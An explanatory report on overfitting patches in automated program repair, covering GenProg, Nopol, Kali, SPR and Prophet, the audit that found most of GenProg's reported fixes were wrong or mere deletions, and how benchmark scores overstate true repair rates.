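# Overfitting patches in automated program repair, from GenProg to language-model agents

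## How a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

An automated program repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, and edits the program's code until every test passes. Over more than a decade, these tools have moved from randomly recombining existing code to using language models that read a whole project and rewrite parts of it.

Each test checks the program on particular inputs, and no finite set of tests covers everything a program should do. An edit can therefore pass every test and still leave the program wrong elsewhere, sometimes more wrong than before. Researchers call such an edit an overfitting patch. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on telling correct patches from incorrect ones, points out that these patches slow debugging, because developers have to discover by hand that they are wrong. Overfitting patches also make published results less reliable, because a tool's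 score is usually the number of faults for which its patch passed the tests. The value of that score depends on how many of the passing patches are wrong, and on whether the problem gets better or worse as the tools become stronger.

### From faulty program to patch

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, describe the standard setup. A repair tool takes a faulty program and its test suite. At least one test fails, which represents the fault, and the remaining tests pass, which represents the behaviour that the repair must preserve. The tool returns one or more patches (sets of edits to the source code) that make the whole suite pass.

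GenProg, the best-known early tool, records which statements each test executes and concentrates its edits on those that only the failing test reaches, as Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *GenProg* (2012). It then creates a population of variants by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program. It writes no new code, on the theory that a program that gets something wrong in one place probably gets it right in another. GenProg runs the tests on every variant, favours those that pass more, recombines them and repeats. The search stops when one variant passes every test or the time runs out. A last step removes edits that don't affect the test results.

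In generate-and-validate repair, a tool proposes many candidate patches and keeps those that pass the tests. The candidates it can produce are its search space. The tool judges candidates only by their test results, so it stops searching if a wrong one passes.

A fuller specification would help. *Program Repair* (2022), a monograph on the field, contrasts tests with constraints, which are logical conditions that can cover a range of inputs or all of them. For example, a constraint can state a condition that a sorting function's output must meet for every input. Programmers seldom write these down. Smith, Barr and colleagues found in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) that only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian Linux distribution depended on the most popular Python library for writing such constraints, known as contracts. Tests are widely available, so they became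 the specification by default.

### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A patch is plausible if it passes every test used to accept it. It is correct if it makes the program behave as intended, including on untested inputs. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct.

"Overfitting" comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it matches its training data closely but does badly on new data. Smith and colleagues applied the idea to program repair. The tests available to the repair tool are the training data, and a second suite, held out from the tool, is the new data. A patch overfits if it passes the first suite but fails part of the second.

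Plausibility is easy to establish by running the tests, but correctness is harder because it requires an oracle, which is whatever determines what the program should have done. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible oracles: an existing assertion, a newly written test, a reference program, or a human reviewer. Most studies rely on the reference patch, which is the project developers' own fix. Under the usual rule, which Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) state in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, a patch counts as correct if it is identical to the developers' fix or if the analysts judge it equivalent in behaviour.

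Requiring a patch to match the developers' code exactly would be too strict. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from that code. But judgements of equivalence can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues traced a patch that three tools had produced for a fault in a Java charting library. One tool's group labelled it correct, another labelled it overfitting, and the third left it as unknown. Outside annotators called it overfitting. After an exchange of emails, the two groups that had not accepted the patch agreed that it was correct. A label of "correct" is therefore an expert opinion, and a failing run on a new input is firmer evidence, at least where nobody disputes the expected output.

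### A wrong patch for an absolute-value function

The following function should return the absolute value of an integer. It is correct for zero and positive numbers but wrong for every negative number.

```
def absolute(x):
    return x
```

Its suite has three tests. Those at 0 and 3 pass. The test at −2 expects 2, gets −2 and fails. A correct patch changes the sign of all negative numbers:

```
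def absolute(x):
    if x < 0:
        return -x
    return x
```

Another patch also passes all three tests:

```
def absolute(x):
    if x == -2:
        return 2
    return x
```

The patch corrects the result for one negative number and leaves the results for all the others unchanged. This is special-casing, where code recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs only for them. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) calls it the "classical case" of overfitting with a single failing test.

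Overfitting can also be less obvious. Suppose a tool already has the shape of the correct patch and only has to choose the whole number c in the condition `x < c`. The condition must be true for the test at −2 and false for the test at 3. The test at 0 has no influence, since changing the sign of 0 does nothing. Five values of c, from −1 to 3, pass all three tests, but only 0 and 1 give a correct function. With c = −1, the function still returns the wrong result for −1. With c = 2 or c = 3, it turns 1 into −1, an error the original program did not make. Adding tests at −1 and 1 would rule out all three incorrect values.

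Nopol is a tool that repairs `if` conditions in Java programs. It works out from test runs what value a condition must take in each test, then uses a solver to construct a condition that meets these requirements. *Nopol* (2018) reports a fault in a real mathematics library that four passing tests and one failing test exercised. The tool returned the condition `sorted.length <= intPos`, which makes every test pass but is wrong. With one additional test, Nopol could generate a correct patch.

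### Passing a crash test by deleting a feature

A test for a crash often checks only that the program is still running afterwards, so a program that does nothing will usually pass. Le Goues and colleagues give an example from nullhttpd, a small web server. A POST request, which submits data to the server, includes the length of that data, and nullhttpd used this number without checking it. An attacker could send a negative length, overflow the server's memory, and crash the server or take control of it. The test for this fault sends such a request and checks that the server is still running.

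One variant of the program passes the first test by processing no requests. Le Goues and colleagues rule it out with a second test, which fetches an ordinary page and compares it with the expected text. GenProg then finds a sound repair by copying a length check from another function in the same program. But a variant that serves pages and drops every POST request would also pass both tests, and users could no longer submit forms. Ruling out that variant requires a test that sends a harmless POST request.

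Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that most plausible patches from GenProg and two related tools were equivalent to deleting functionality. Often the failing test was the only one that exercised the deleted feature, so removing it made no other test fail. In one case, the image-file library libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow. The test suite included a case where the check fired wrongly but none where it needed to fire, so patches that removed the check passed. Removing it reopened a security hole from an earlier version that could let a remote attacker run their own code.

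Qi and colleagues argue that thin test suites may be good enough for human developers, who understand the wider program and want it to work. A repair tool has only the tests to guide it, so it lacks this protection against wrong patches. However, Smith and colleagues found that novice programmers also overfit to tests.

### Incomplete fixes and regressions

The special-casing patch leaves part of the fault in place, while the deletion breaks something that used to work. Yu and colleagues define this difference by dividing all possible inputs into I_bug, which the faulty program handles wrongly, and I_correct, which it handles properly. A perfect patch corrects the program's behavior on every input in I_bug and breaks it on none in I_correct. An incomplete fix corrects it on only some of I_bug, while a regression breaks it on at least one input in I_correct, and the same patch can do both.

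Patches to the absolute-value function can illustrate every combination. Each row below shows a patch that returns −x when its condition holds and x otherwise. All four patches pass the three original tests.

| Condition | Result at −5 | Result at −2 (tested) | Result at 1 | Result at 3 (tested) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | correct |
| x = −2 | −5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | incomplete fix |
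| x < 3 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 3 | regression |
| −3 < x < 3 | −5 | 2 | −1 | 3 | both |

Yu and colleagues ran Nopol on 224 real faults in Java programs to see how often each kind occurs in practice, and obtained patches for 42 of them. They then ran the patched programs on extra generated tests, taking the expected outputs from the developers' fixed versions. These tests exposed problems in 26 of the 42 patches. Thirteen were incomplete fixes and 19 introduced regressions, with 6 patches in both groups. The other 16 passed all the extra tests, but the researchers read them and judged 14 to be wrong as well, so even a large batch of generated tests can miss the inputs that expose a wrong patch.

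The division also affects how a wrong patch can be detected. On inputs that the old program handled correctly, its output can serve as the oracle, so a tool can generate regression tests in bulk. On inputs in I_bug, the old output is wrong, so detecting an incomplete fix requires an independent source of correct answers. For example, a test generator that used the faulty absolute-value function as its oracle would record −5 as the expected output for −5, and any patch that passed this test would preserve the fault.

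### Measuring the damage

Suppose a tool attempts N faults and submits at most one patch for each. C of its patches are correct and W are overfitting. For the remaining faults it finds no patch, or a patch that fails. Four measures follow:

- the reported rate, (C + W)/N, which is the score on a benchmark;
- the true rate, C/N;
- the overfitting share, W/(C + W), which is the fraction of plausible patches that are wrong;
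- the inflation, W/N, which is the reported rate minus the true rate.

In the Nopol experiment, 42 of the 224 bugs received a patch that passed every test, for a reported repair rate of 18.8%. Only 2 of those patches were correct, so the true rate was 0.9%. The other 40 patches, 95% of the total, were overfitting, and counting them as repairs inflated the rate by 17.9 percentage points.

The overfitting share and the inflation can move in opposite directions. Take two invented systems, each of which attempts the same 100 tasks:

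| | Correct (C) | Overfitting (W) | Reported rate | True rate | Overfitting share | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 5 | 15 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 15 points |
| Stronger system | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60% | 25% | 20 points |

The stronger system is far better, and its patches are much more likely to be right, but its score overstates its ability by more than the weaker system's does. This inflation equals the overfitting share multiplied by the reported rate. Here the share falls to a third of its old value while the reported rate quadruples, so the inflation rises. If a tool rarely passes the tests, its score can't be inflated by much, even if every passing patch is wrong. The overfitting share is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust a patch, while leaderboard readers need to know the inflation.

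The results of these formulas depend on what one counts, because some tools return dozens of patches for one bug. Suppose a tool returns nine wrong patches and one right one for one bug, and a single right patch for another. Counted by patches, its overfitting share is 9/11, or 82%. Counted by bugs, with a bug treated as fixed if any of its patches is correct, the share is zero. If only the first patch for each bug counts, the share depends on the order in which the tool produced the patches. Wu and colleagues decline to pool rates from different studies, partly because the denominators differ in ways like these.

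Treating C/N as the true rate assumes that the tests sometimes pass wrong patches (false acceptance) but never fail correct ones (false rejection). If the tests fail R correct patches, the true rate is (C + R)/N, and the score overstates the tool's ability by (W − R)/N. When R exceeds W, the score understates the tool's ability.

### Generations of tools, and the benchmarks that score them

GenProg and other first-generation tools searched for patches by mutating and recombining code. SemFix, Nopol and Angelix use constraint-based synthesis, which turns test runs into logical constraints and has a solver construct code that meets them. Their patches fit the tests by design but may be wrong on other inputs. Prophet added learned ranking, using a statistical model trained on developers' past fixes to put the candidates that look most like successful patches first. Later tools use language models,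 including coding agents that read a repository, edit files and run tests over many steps. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes agents that handle the entire process, from understanding the problem report to validating the patch.

Language-model agents now often start from a written description of the problem instead of a failing test, and they may write their own tests. Wu and colleagues warn that these tests can reflect the same misreading that produced the patch. After the agent finishes, the benchmark runs its own tests. A wrong patch that passes them is still an overfitting patch as defined here, even though the agent never had those tests to fit.

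Four benchmarks supply much of the evidence:

- The GenProg set has 105 defects in C programs, though Qi and colleagues concluded that 36 of them were deliberate changes of functionality and not faults at all.
- IntroClass has 998 faulty versions of six small C programs, all homework from a first-year programming course, with two independent test suites for each program.
- Defects4J collects real faults from open-source Java projects (395 in the version available to Yu and colleagues), each with the developers' fix and at least one test that exposes the fault.
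- SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks drawn from problem reports in 12 Python repositories, with two widely used subsets, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500). Its headline measure is the resolve rate, the share of tasks for which a system's patch passes the benchmark's tests. This is the reported rate, (C + W)/N, and some of those tests are weak enough to let wrong patches through.

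## What re-examining GenProg's reported fixes showed

In 2012, GenProg's developers published what they believed to be the largest evaluation of a repair tool to date. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source C programs, at an average cost of $7.32 per fix in rented computing time. The programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests in total. The developers of two related tools, AE and RSRepair, then reported that AE had fixed 54 of the same 105 defects and that RSRepair had fixed all 24 it was tested on. In 2015 Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches and found that GenProg had correctly fixed 2 defects, AE 3 and RSRepair 2.

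### How GenProg searches for a patch

The 2012 evaluation used a newer version of the search outlined earlier. It stores each candidate as a short list of edits, such as "replace statement 81 with a copy of statement 44". Le Goues and colleagues describe five steps in a run.

1. **Locating the fault.** A statement gets a weight of 1.0 if only failing tests reach it, 0.1 if both failing and passing tests do, and 0 if no test does.
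2. **Creating candidates.** GenProg starts with 40 empty edit lists and adds one random edit to each. It picks a statement at random, in proportion to the weights, and then deletes it, inserts another statement before it, or replaces it, with equal probability. At least one test must execute the statement that GenProg copies, and its variables must be available in the new place.
3. **Scoring.** Each candidate runs on all the failing tests and a random tenth of the passing ones. Its score, or fitness, is the number of originally passing tests that it passes plus twice the number of originally failing tests that it passes. Only the candidates with the best scores go through the full suite.
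4. **Recombining.** GenProg favours high scorers as parents. It joins the edit lists of two parents, drops each edit with a probability of one half to make a child, and then adds a fresh random edit to every parent and child.
5. **Stopping.** The run ends when a candidate passes the full suite, or after 10 rounds or 12 hours.

GenProg made ten such runs for each defect, each with a different random seed.

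The score is meant to steer the search by keeping candidates that are partly right, but it can't do this for most defects in this set because they have only one failing test. Suppose a program fails one of its 78 tests. Ignoring sampling, the unpatched program scores 77 and a plausible patch scores 79. Any candidate that still fails that test scores at most 77, however close it comes to the right behaviour. In the absolute-value example, a variant that returned 1 for −2 would be closer to the expected 2 than the original was, but would score no higher. The search can use the score to drop candidates that break something, but not to identify those that are closer to a fix.

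Qi and colleagues argue that genetic search easily turns into random search under these conditions. RSRepair is some evidence for this. Its developers kept GenProg's machinery but replaced the genetic search with a random one, and reported that it found patches faster and in fewer trials. AE doesn't combine edits. It tries every single-edit patch, skipping any it can identify as equivalent to one already tried.

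### Patches that failed their own tests

Qi and colleagues first checked whether the published patches were plausible by running the patched programs on the test inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one input from the test suite they had passed. The same was true of 27 of AE's 54 patches and 76 of the 120 RSRepair patches in the audit. For 37 of the 55 defects GenProg had reportedly fixed, none of its patches produced the correct outputs.

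The cause was how the test scripts decided whether a test had passed. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 conventionally means success. A program can print the wrong output and still return 0. For libtiff, the image-file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy; it is called a weak oracle in this report. The suite had the right inputs to expose these patches, but those scripts didn't compare the outputs with the expected ones.

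The script that runs the php interpreter's tests is itself a PHP program, and GenProg's test harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behaviour of the program that was testing it. The harness also ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a test script that crashed counted as a pass. The conference slides for *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) include an accepted php patch whose main function does nothing except exit with code 0.

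The audit reduced the number of fixes only in these two programs. GenProg's 55 reported fixes included 28 in php and 17 in libtiff, but only 5 of the php defects and 3 of the libtiff defects still had a plausible patch after the audit. All 10 defects reported fixed in the other six programs still had one. GenProg's developers were only partly responsible for the errors. They wrote the php harness, but as far as Qi and colleagues could establish, libtiff's own developers wrote the exit-code scripts.

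### The correct patches, and the deletions

Qi and colleagues then read each remaining patch in context and compared it with the developers' version. Five of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct, and they fixed two defects. RSRepair had four correct patches for the same two defects. AE had one correct patch for each of three defects.

The full version of the audit by Qi and colleagues describes these successes, which are modest. One patch deletes an obsolete check from php. Another deletes code from Python that handled two-digit years. The code worked, but Python's developers had removed the feature on purpose, and the benchmark counted its removal as a bug fix. This defect is one of the 36 deliberate changes of functionality in the set, so GenProg correctly repaired at most one of the 69 real bugs. AE's third correct patch copies an existing `if` statement to a second location, which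 fixes the parsing of web addresses that contain question marks. It is the only correct patch from the three tools that adds code, and it works the way GenProg's designers had hoped patches would.

Readers of the 2012 evaluation had little chance to notice any of this. Le Goues and colleagues discussed two patches in detail. They rightly judged the Python patch to be as functionally correct as the developers' change. The other patch fixed a crash in php, but according to Qi and colleagues, GenProg had found it only with hints from a human. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledged that they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches by hand, but still concluded that GenProg's repairs were "often functionally equivalent to the human patches".

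Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting one `return` or `exit`. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27. Counted by defect, the figures are 14 of 18 for GenProg and 8 of 10 for RSRepair, while AE's stays the same. Many of these patches looked more elaborate than a deletion because GenProg can combine several edits whose net effect is to disable one piece of functionality.

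Besides the libtiff patch that reopened a security hole, several others were harmful. Patches for fbc, a BASIC compiler, removed an overcautious check that had been preventing a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A patch for the compression tool gzip left it unable to decompress non-zero files. A php patch broke the assignment of integer values to array elements. Other patches deleted the code that gives variables their starting values, so test results depended on whatever was in memory, and the same patch could pass on one machine and fail on another.

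A few deletions were defensible, although Qi and colleagues count them as incorrect. Some patches avoided memory errors by never releasing the memory, which creates a leak but may postpone the crash indefinitely. Human developers sometimes do the same. Another patch let the web server lighttpd start despite an unknown setting in its configuration file.

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, introduced GenProg in 2009. Qi and colleagues examined the patches for 11 defects from that paper and a companion paper, and found that 9 were wrong. The two correct patches were for toy programs of under 30 lines. A patch for `look`, a dictionary search tool, made the program exit immediately, and it passed because the correct output in every test was empty. The patch for the nullhttpd web server made it answer every POST request with an error.

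Le Goues and colleagues reported a sound repair for nullhttpd, but the passing tests in that experiment included POST requests. They also wrote that GenProg's patch for `uniq`, which removes repeated lines from a file, deleted faulty code without degrading untested functionality. But Qi and colleagues' audit found that the 2009 patch made `uniq` treat its input file as empty.

### Kali, a tool that can only remove things

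If nearly all the plausible patches were deletions, a tool that could only delete functionality should score about as well. Qi and colleagues built Kali to test this. Kali can force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, insert a `return` into a function, or remove a statement. It cannot write new code or copy existing code.

Kali first ranks the program's statements by how many failing tests execute them, with the most first. It breaks ties in favor of statements that fewer passing tests execute, and then those that run later in the failing tests. It takes the top 500 and tries the `if` changes on each in order, then the `return` insertions, then the removals. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, compared with tens of thousands for the earlier tools. Kali usually found its patches within tens of minutes. It also searched the whole program, whereas a person had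 to tell GenProg which source file to edit.

With the corrected test scripts, Kali produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3. GenProg had 18 and 2, and AE had 27 and 3. Kali's 27 include every one of GenProg's 18. (Even the corrected libtiff scripts did not compare images completely, so Qi and colleagues threw out seven of Kali's libtiff patches by hand.)

Kali serves as a control because its score is roughly what a tool that cannot write or copy code can achieve on this benchmark. GenProg, though more complex, did not beat it. Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches as clues rather than as fixes, because a deletion that makes a failing test pass often points to the faulty line or at least to the faulty feature.

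### Rerunning GenProg with stronger tests

GenProg's incorrect patches could be blamed on weak tests, since the patches passed the tests it was given. Qi and colleagues therefore checked whether better tests would have led it to better patches. They repaired the php harness, made the libtiff scripts compare outputs, and added a test to expose each wrong patch that had survived. They then repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch, with the same random seed.

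The reruns produced 13 new patches, for one defect in libtiff and one in lighttpd, and all 13 were wrong. When the researchers added two more tests to rule these out and ran GenProg again, it found no patches.

With better tests, GenProg found no patches for the defects it had previously patched incorrectly. Either its search space contains no correct patches for these defects, or the search did not reach them; both explanations are likely. In support of the first, Qi and colleagues cite SPR, a later tool whose search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's search space.

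GenProg would still have been more useful with the stronger tests. Its two correct fixes would remain, and developers would not have to look through wrong patches for 16 other defects. But the researchers wrote the extra tests specifically to reject the wrong patches GenProg had produced, and kept adding tests until none of those patches passed. Some wrong patches would probably pass an ordinary suite written before anyone had seen them.

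### The overfitting share, and where "92% to 98%" comes from

The audit is detailed enough to calculate each tool's overfitting share. The unit in the table is the defect, which counts as fixed if at least one of the tool's patches for it is correct.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Overfitting share | Share of attempted defects without a correct patch |
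|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 16/18 = 89% | 103/105 = 98% |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 24/27 = 89% | 102/105 = 97% |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% | 22/24 = 92% |
| Kali | 105 | none before the audit | 27 | 3 | 24/27 = 89% | 102/105 = 97% |

Later papers often give a higher figure. Ye and colleagues, for example, give an overfitting rate of 92% to 98% for the three tools in the audit. That range matches the last column for GenProg, AE and RSRepair, so the figure seems to come from dividing by all the defects each tool attempted. Dividing by the reported fixes would give 92% to 96%.

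The last column counts every defect without a correct patch, so it does not measure overfitting. Of the 103 defects that GenProg failed to fix correctly, 16 had overfitting patches, 37 had only patches that gave wrong outputs on the test inputs, and 50 had no patch. A tool that attempted 105 defects and returned only one patch, which was correct, would have a rate of 99% by this method, although none of its patches overfitted. GenProg correctly fixed one in nine of the defects for which it had a plausible patch, not the one in fifty implied by the 98% figure.

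The audit counts a patch as "plausible" only if the patched program passes the tests and gives the right output on every test input. All 55 of GenProg's reported fixes passed the tests as the harness ran them. If that were enough to make a patch plausible, GenProg's overfitting share would be 53 out of 55, or 96%. The stricter count is better for comparing tools because it separates overfitting from faulty checks. GenProg's reported rate was 52% and its true rate was 2%. About 35 of those 50 percentage points came from the faulty checks, and about 15 from overfitting.

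Counting patches instead of defects gives 95% for GenProg, 91% for RSRepair and 89% for AE. RSRepair's figures are the least certain. It was tested only on defects that GenProg had reportedly fixed, the audit covered only the first five patches for each defect, and the share by defect is based on only ten defects, so one more correct patch would change it by ten points.

### How far to trust the audit

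The audit's evidence is strongest for the patches labeled incorrect. Each of them fails on a specific input, and wherever Qi and colleagues had to write a new test, the developers' version passes it. They published the tests, so anyone can check. Only a handful of patches are labeled correct, and each behaves like the developers' own change.

Ye and colleagues list three general weaknesses of labelling patches by hand: the analyst may not understand the program, may be biased, and cannot keep up with the number of patches. In a later collection of 638 patches, they found 10 overfitting patches that the tools' own developers had labelled correct. The usual worry is that researchers are too lenient with their own tool, but two of the auditors in this audit, Long and Rinard, had an incentive to be too harsh because they were developing the competing tools SPR and Prophet. The published tests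 are the best answer to that concern. Labelling by hand was manageable for 181 plausible patches, but Ye and colleagues cite a later experiment that produced more than 66,000.

A hand audit also can't separate the quality of a tool from the quality of the tests it was given. The 89% figure comes from running GenProg on eight C programs whose test suites often barely exercised the faulty feature. Qi and colleagues expect deletions to succeed less often when the tests cover that feature better.

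Before the audit, GenProg developers Le Goues and colleagues had argued that removing code need not reduce functionality, and that disabling a feature is often a legitimate response to a security hole. Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, gave Qi and colleagues feedback on a draft of the audit. In 2015 the GenProg group and others published an expanded benchmark of 185 defects, which Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues described in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. They conceded part of the audit's point, though they did not write the paper as a rebuttal. They noted that an empty program can pass a test that only searches the output for a known bad string, and they added a rule that no test may accept a program with "explicitly degenerate behavior", such as crashing on launch. They also said that tests do not settle the quality of a repair.

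Even so, a defect in the new benchmark still counted as repaired when a patch passed the tests. Le Goues and colleagues reported GenProg repairs for 17 of the 24 libtiff defects, the same number as in 2012. Qi and colleagues had found plausible GenProg patches for only three of them, and they noted that the new benchmark's libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

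## Counting right and wrong patches in a tool's search space

A repair tool can return a correct patch only if its search space contains one, and GenProg's contained very few. Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of GenProg's auditors, built the tools SPR and Prophet to search a richer space. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), they counted the patches in that space and found that correct ones were still rare, while wrong patches that passed every test were often hundreds of times more common. Enlarging the space could leave both tools with fewer correct repairs.

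### How SPR and Prophet build candidates

Both tools rank a program's statements by how closely the test runs link them to the fault, take the top 200, and apply a fixed set of edit patterns to each. Some patterns extend an `if` condition, put a new condition around a statement, or insert a conditional `return` or jump, so the tools, unlike GenProg, can write conditions that appear nowhere in the program. Other patterns initialise memory, swap one variable, constant or function for another, or copy a statement and change a value in the copy.

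Many patterns contain a blank where the new condition will go, and there are too many possible conditions to test each one. SPR handles this in stages, as Long and Rinard explain in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*. It first reruns the failing test, forcing the blank to true or false each time the program reaches it. If no sequence of values makes the test pass, SPR drops the pattern and with it every condition that could have filled the blank. This step eliminated over 99% of the patterns with blanks. For the rest, SPR records the program's variables during the runs and looks for a condition that gives the same true or false values that made the test pass.

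One of the php faults crashed the interpreter when a program created a date period from an empty value. SPR found that the program gave the right output if the blank condition was true the last time the program reached it. SPR then filled the blank with `isostr != 0`, which behaves the same as the developers' fix.

SPR and Prophet search the same space and differ only in the order in which they test candidate patches. SPR follows hand-written rules that put changes to existing conditions first and most copied or replaced statements near the end. Prophet uses a ranking learned from past patches written by people.

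### Few correct patches, many wrong ones

Long and Rinard used the 69 real defects in the GenProg set, leaving out the 36 deliberate changes of functionality. They varied the search space in three ways:

- the number of statements to edit (100, 200, 300 or 2,000);
- whether new conditions could use `<` and `>` and compare two variables, or only test whether a variable equals a constant;
- whether a replacement value could be a small expression, such as the sum of two variables.

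These choices give 16 configurations, and the baseline is 200 statements with neither extension. Long and Rinard checked all 1,104 combinations of defect and configuration for a correct patch. For 45 of the 69 defects, no configuration contained one. Most of the other 24 defects had at most one correct patch in any configuration, and none had more than four. They then ran both tools on these 24 defects in every configuration, for a total of 768 runs of up to 12 hours each.

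In the baseline space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for defects outside php, but only 7 were correct, or about 365 wrong patches for each correct one. For php, it found 285 plausible patches, of which 18 were correct, or about 15 wrong patches for each correct one. Across the configurations, Long and Rinard report that there are typically hundreds to a thousand wrong patches per correct one outside php, and tens for php. The number of plausible patches varied widely between defects. Prophet found 1,423 for one libtiff defect and three for a defect in gmp, an arithmetic library.

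Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while no other program in the set has more than 773. Other differences between php and these programs could also matter, but the audit's reruns of GenProg with stronger tests support their explanation.

The ratios probably understate the number of wrong patches. The researchers looked for correct patches in each entire space, but they could count plausible ones only among the candidates a tool tested within 12 hours.

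### Why a larger space led to fewer correct repairs

The largest configuration, with 2,000 statements and both extensions, contained correct patches for 24 defects, five more than the baseline, but both tools did worse in it. The table covers only defects with a correct patch in the search space.

| Tool and space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong plausible patch found first | No plausible patch in 12 hours |
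|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, baseline | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| SPR, baseline | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The last two columns correspond to the two causes that Long and Rinard identify: a wrong patch passes the tests before the tool reaches the correct one, or the tool runs out of time. Both causes can be seen in their intermediate configurations.

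Allowing richer conditions, with the limit still at 200 statements, did not make any more defects fixable, but it quadrupled the number of plausible patches Prophet found, from 2,849 to 11,415. Extra wrong patches do harm only if the tool tests them before the correct one. Prophet never ran out of time on a defect it could have fixed, but it found a wrong patch first for eight of them, up from four, so its correct first patches fell from 15 to 11. SPR's plausible patches also quadrupled, but it still fixed 11 defects correctly.

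Raising the limit to 2,000 statements, with neither extension, mainly made the search longer. It added a correct patch for one more defect to the search space and gave Prophet about twelve times as many candidates for each php defect. Prophet again fixed only 11 defects correctly. It found a wrong patch first for five defects and ran out of time on four, all of them in php.

Weak tests worsen the shortage of time. A tool can discard a candidate as soon as one test fails, but it has to run the whole suite on a wrong patch that passes. Faster computers would reduce timeouts, but a wrong patch could still pass before a correct one. In every configuration, each tool returned a wrong first patch for more defects than it timed out on.

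No larger space beat the baseline for either tool. Tuning may partly explain this, since Long and Rinard had already evaluated the baseline versions on the same defects. They had warned in the SPR paper that a larger space might add plausible but wrong patches and make the correct one harder to find.

### A simple model of the first accepted patch

The effect of wrong patches can be illustrated with a small calculation. It is a simplification and does not come from Long and Rinard. Suppose that a search space contains c correct patches and w wrong patches that pass the tests. At each step, every remaining correct patch is q times as likely to be tried next as every remaining wrong one. Candidates that fail the tests use up time but don't affect which plausible patch comes first, so the model ignores them. The chance that the first accepted patch is correct is then

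cq / (cq + w).

With one correct patch and 500 wrong ones, a tool that tries candidates at random (q = 1) returns the correct patch first with a probability of 1/501, or 0.2%. If the tool is 500 times as likely to try the correct patch as any particular wrong one, the probability is 500/1,000, or 50%. Stronger tests reduce w and help both tools:

| Wrong plausible patches (w) | Random order (q = 1) | Good ranking (q = 500) |
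|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 50 | 2% | 91% |
| 5 | 17% | 99% |

If c is zero, as it probably was for most of GenProg's defects, the probability is zero for any q.

In this model, a larger space can also reduce the number of defects a tool repairs correctly. Suppose each of 19 defects has one correct patch, w is 500 and q is 500. The tool should repair about 9.5 of them correctly. Now suppose a larger space raises the number of defects with a correct patch to 24 but quadruples w to 2,000. The chance for each defect falls to 20%, and the tool should repair only about 4.8 correctly. To keep the chance at 50%, q would also have to quadruple.

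Real search spaces are less uniform. For five of the 19 defects in the baseline space, all in php, every plausible patch that Prophet found was correct, so it could have tested candidates in any order and still found a correct patch, given enough time. For other defects, the space contained hundreds of plausible but incorrect patches alongside the correct one.

### How Prophet learns which patches are likely

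Prophet's ranking is meant to raise q. In *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard trained it on 777 bug fixes by human developers from eight open-source C projects. When they tested Prophet on a program that was also in the training set, they left that program's fixes out of the training data.

For each human fix, Prophet generates the other edits it could have made with its patterns at or near the same place. It describes every edit with 3,515 yes-or-no features. Some concern the kind of edit and the statements around it, such as whether the edit adds a condition before a function call. Most concern how the code uses a variable or constant before and after the edit. These features leave out names, so what Prophet learns from one program can apply to another. Prophet then adjusts a weight for each feature to make the human fixes as probable as possible among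 the alternatives. Training takes less than two hours because it doesn't involve running any of the programs.

To repair a new program, Prophet gives each candidate the score

0.98^r × exp(sum of the weights of its features),

where r is the rank of the edited statement in the list of likely fault locations. It tests the candidates from the highest score to the lowest. The ratio between the scores of a correct patch and a wrong one plays roughly the role of q. For two edits to the same statement, a difference of 6.2 in the summed weights makes the ratio about 500. However, Prophet sorts its candidates and does not draw them at random, so a wrong patch with a slightly higher score always comes first.

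Prophet learned to favour patches that check a value used in a nearby function call or a pointer that nearby code dereferences. It gives low scores to patches that check a global variable or change a variable that nearby code also changes. It also ranks pure deletions low because human developers seldom fix bugs that way. This low ranking counters the most common kind of overfitting patch from GenProg.

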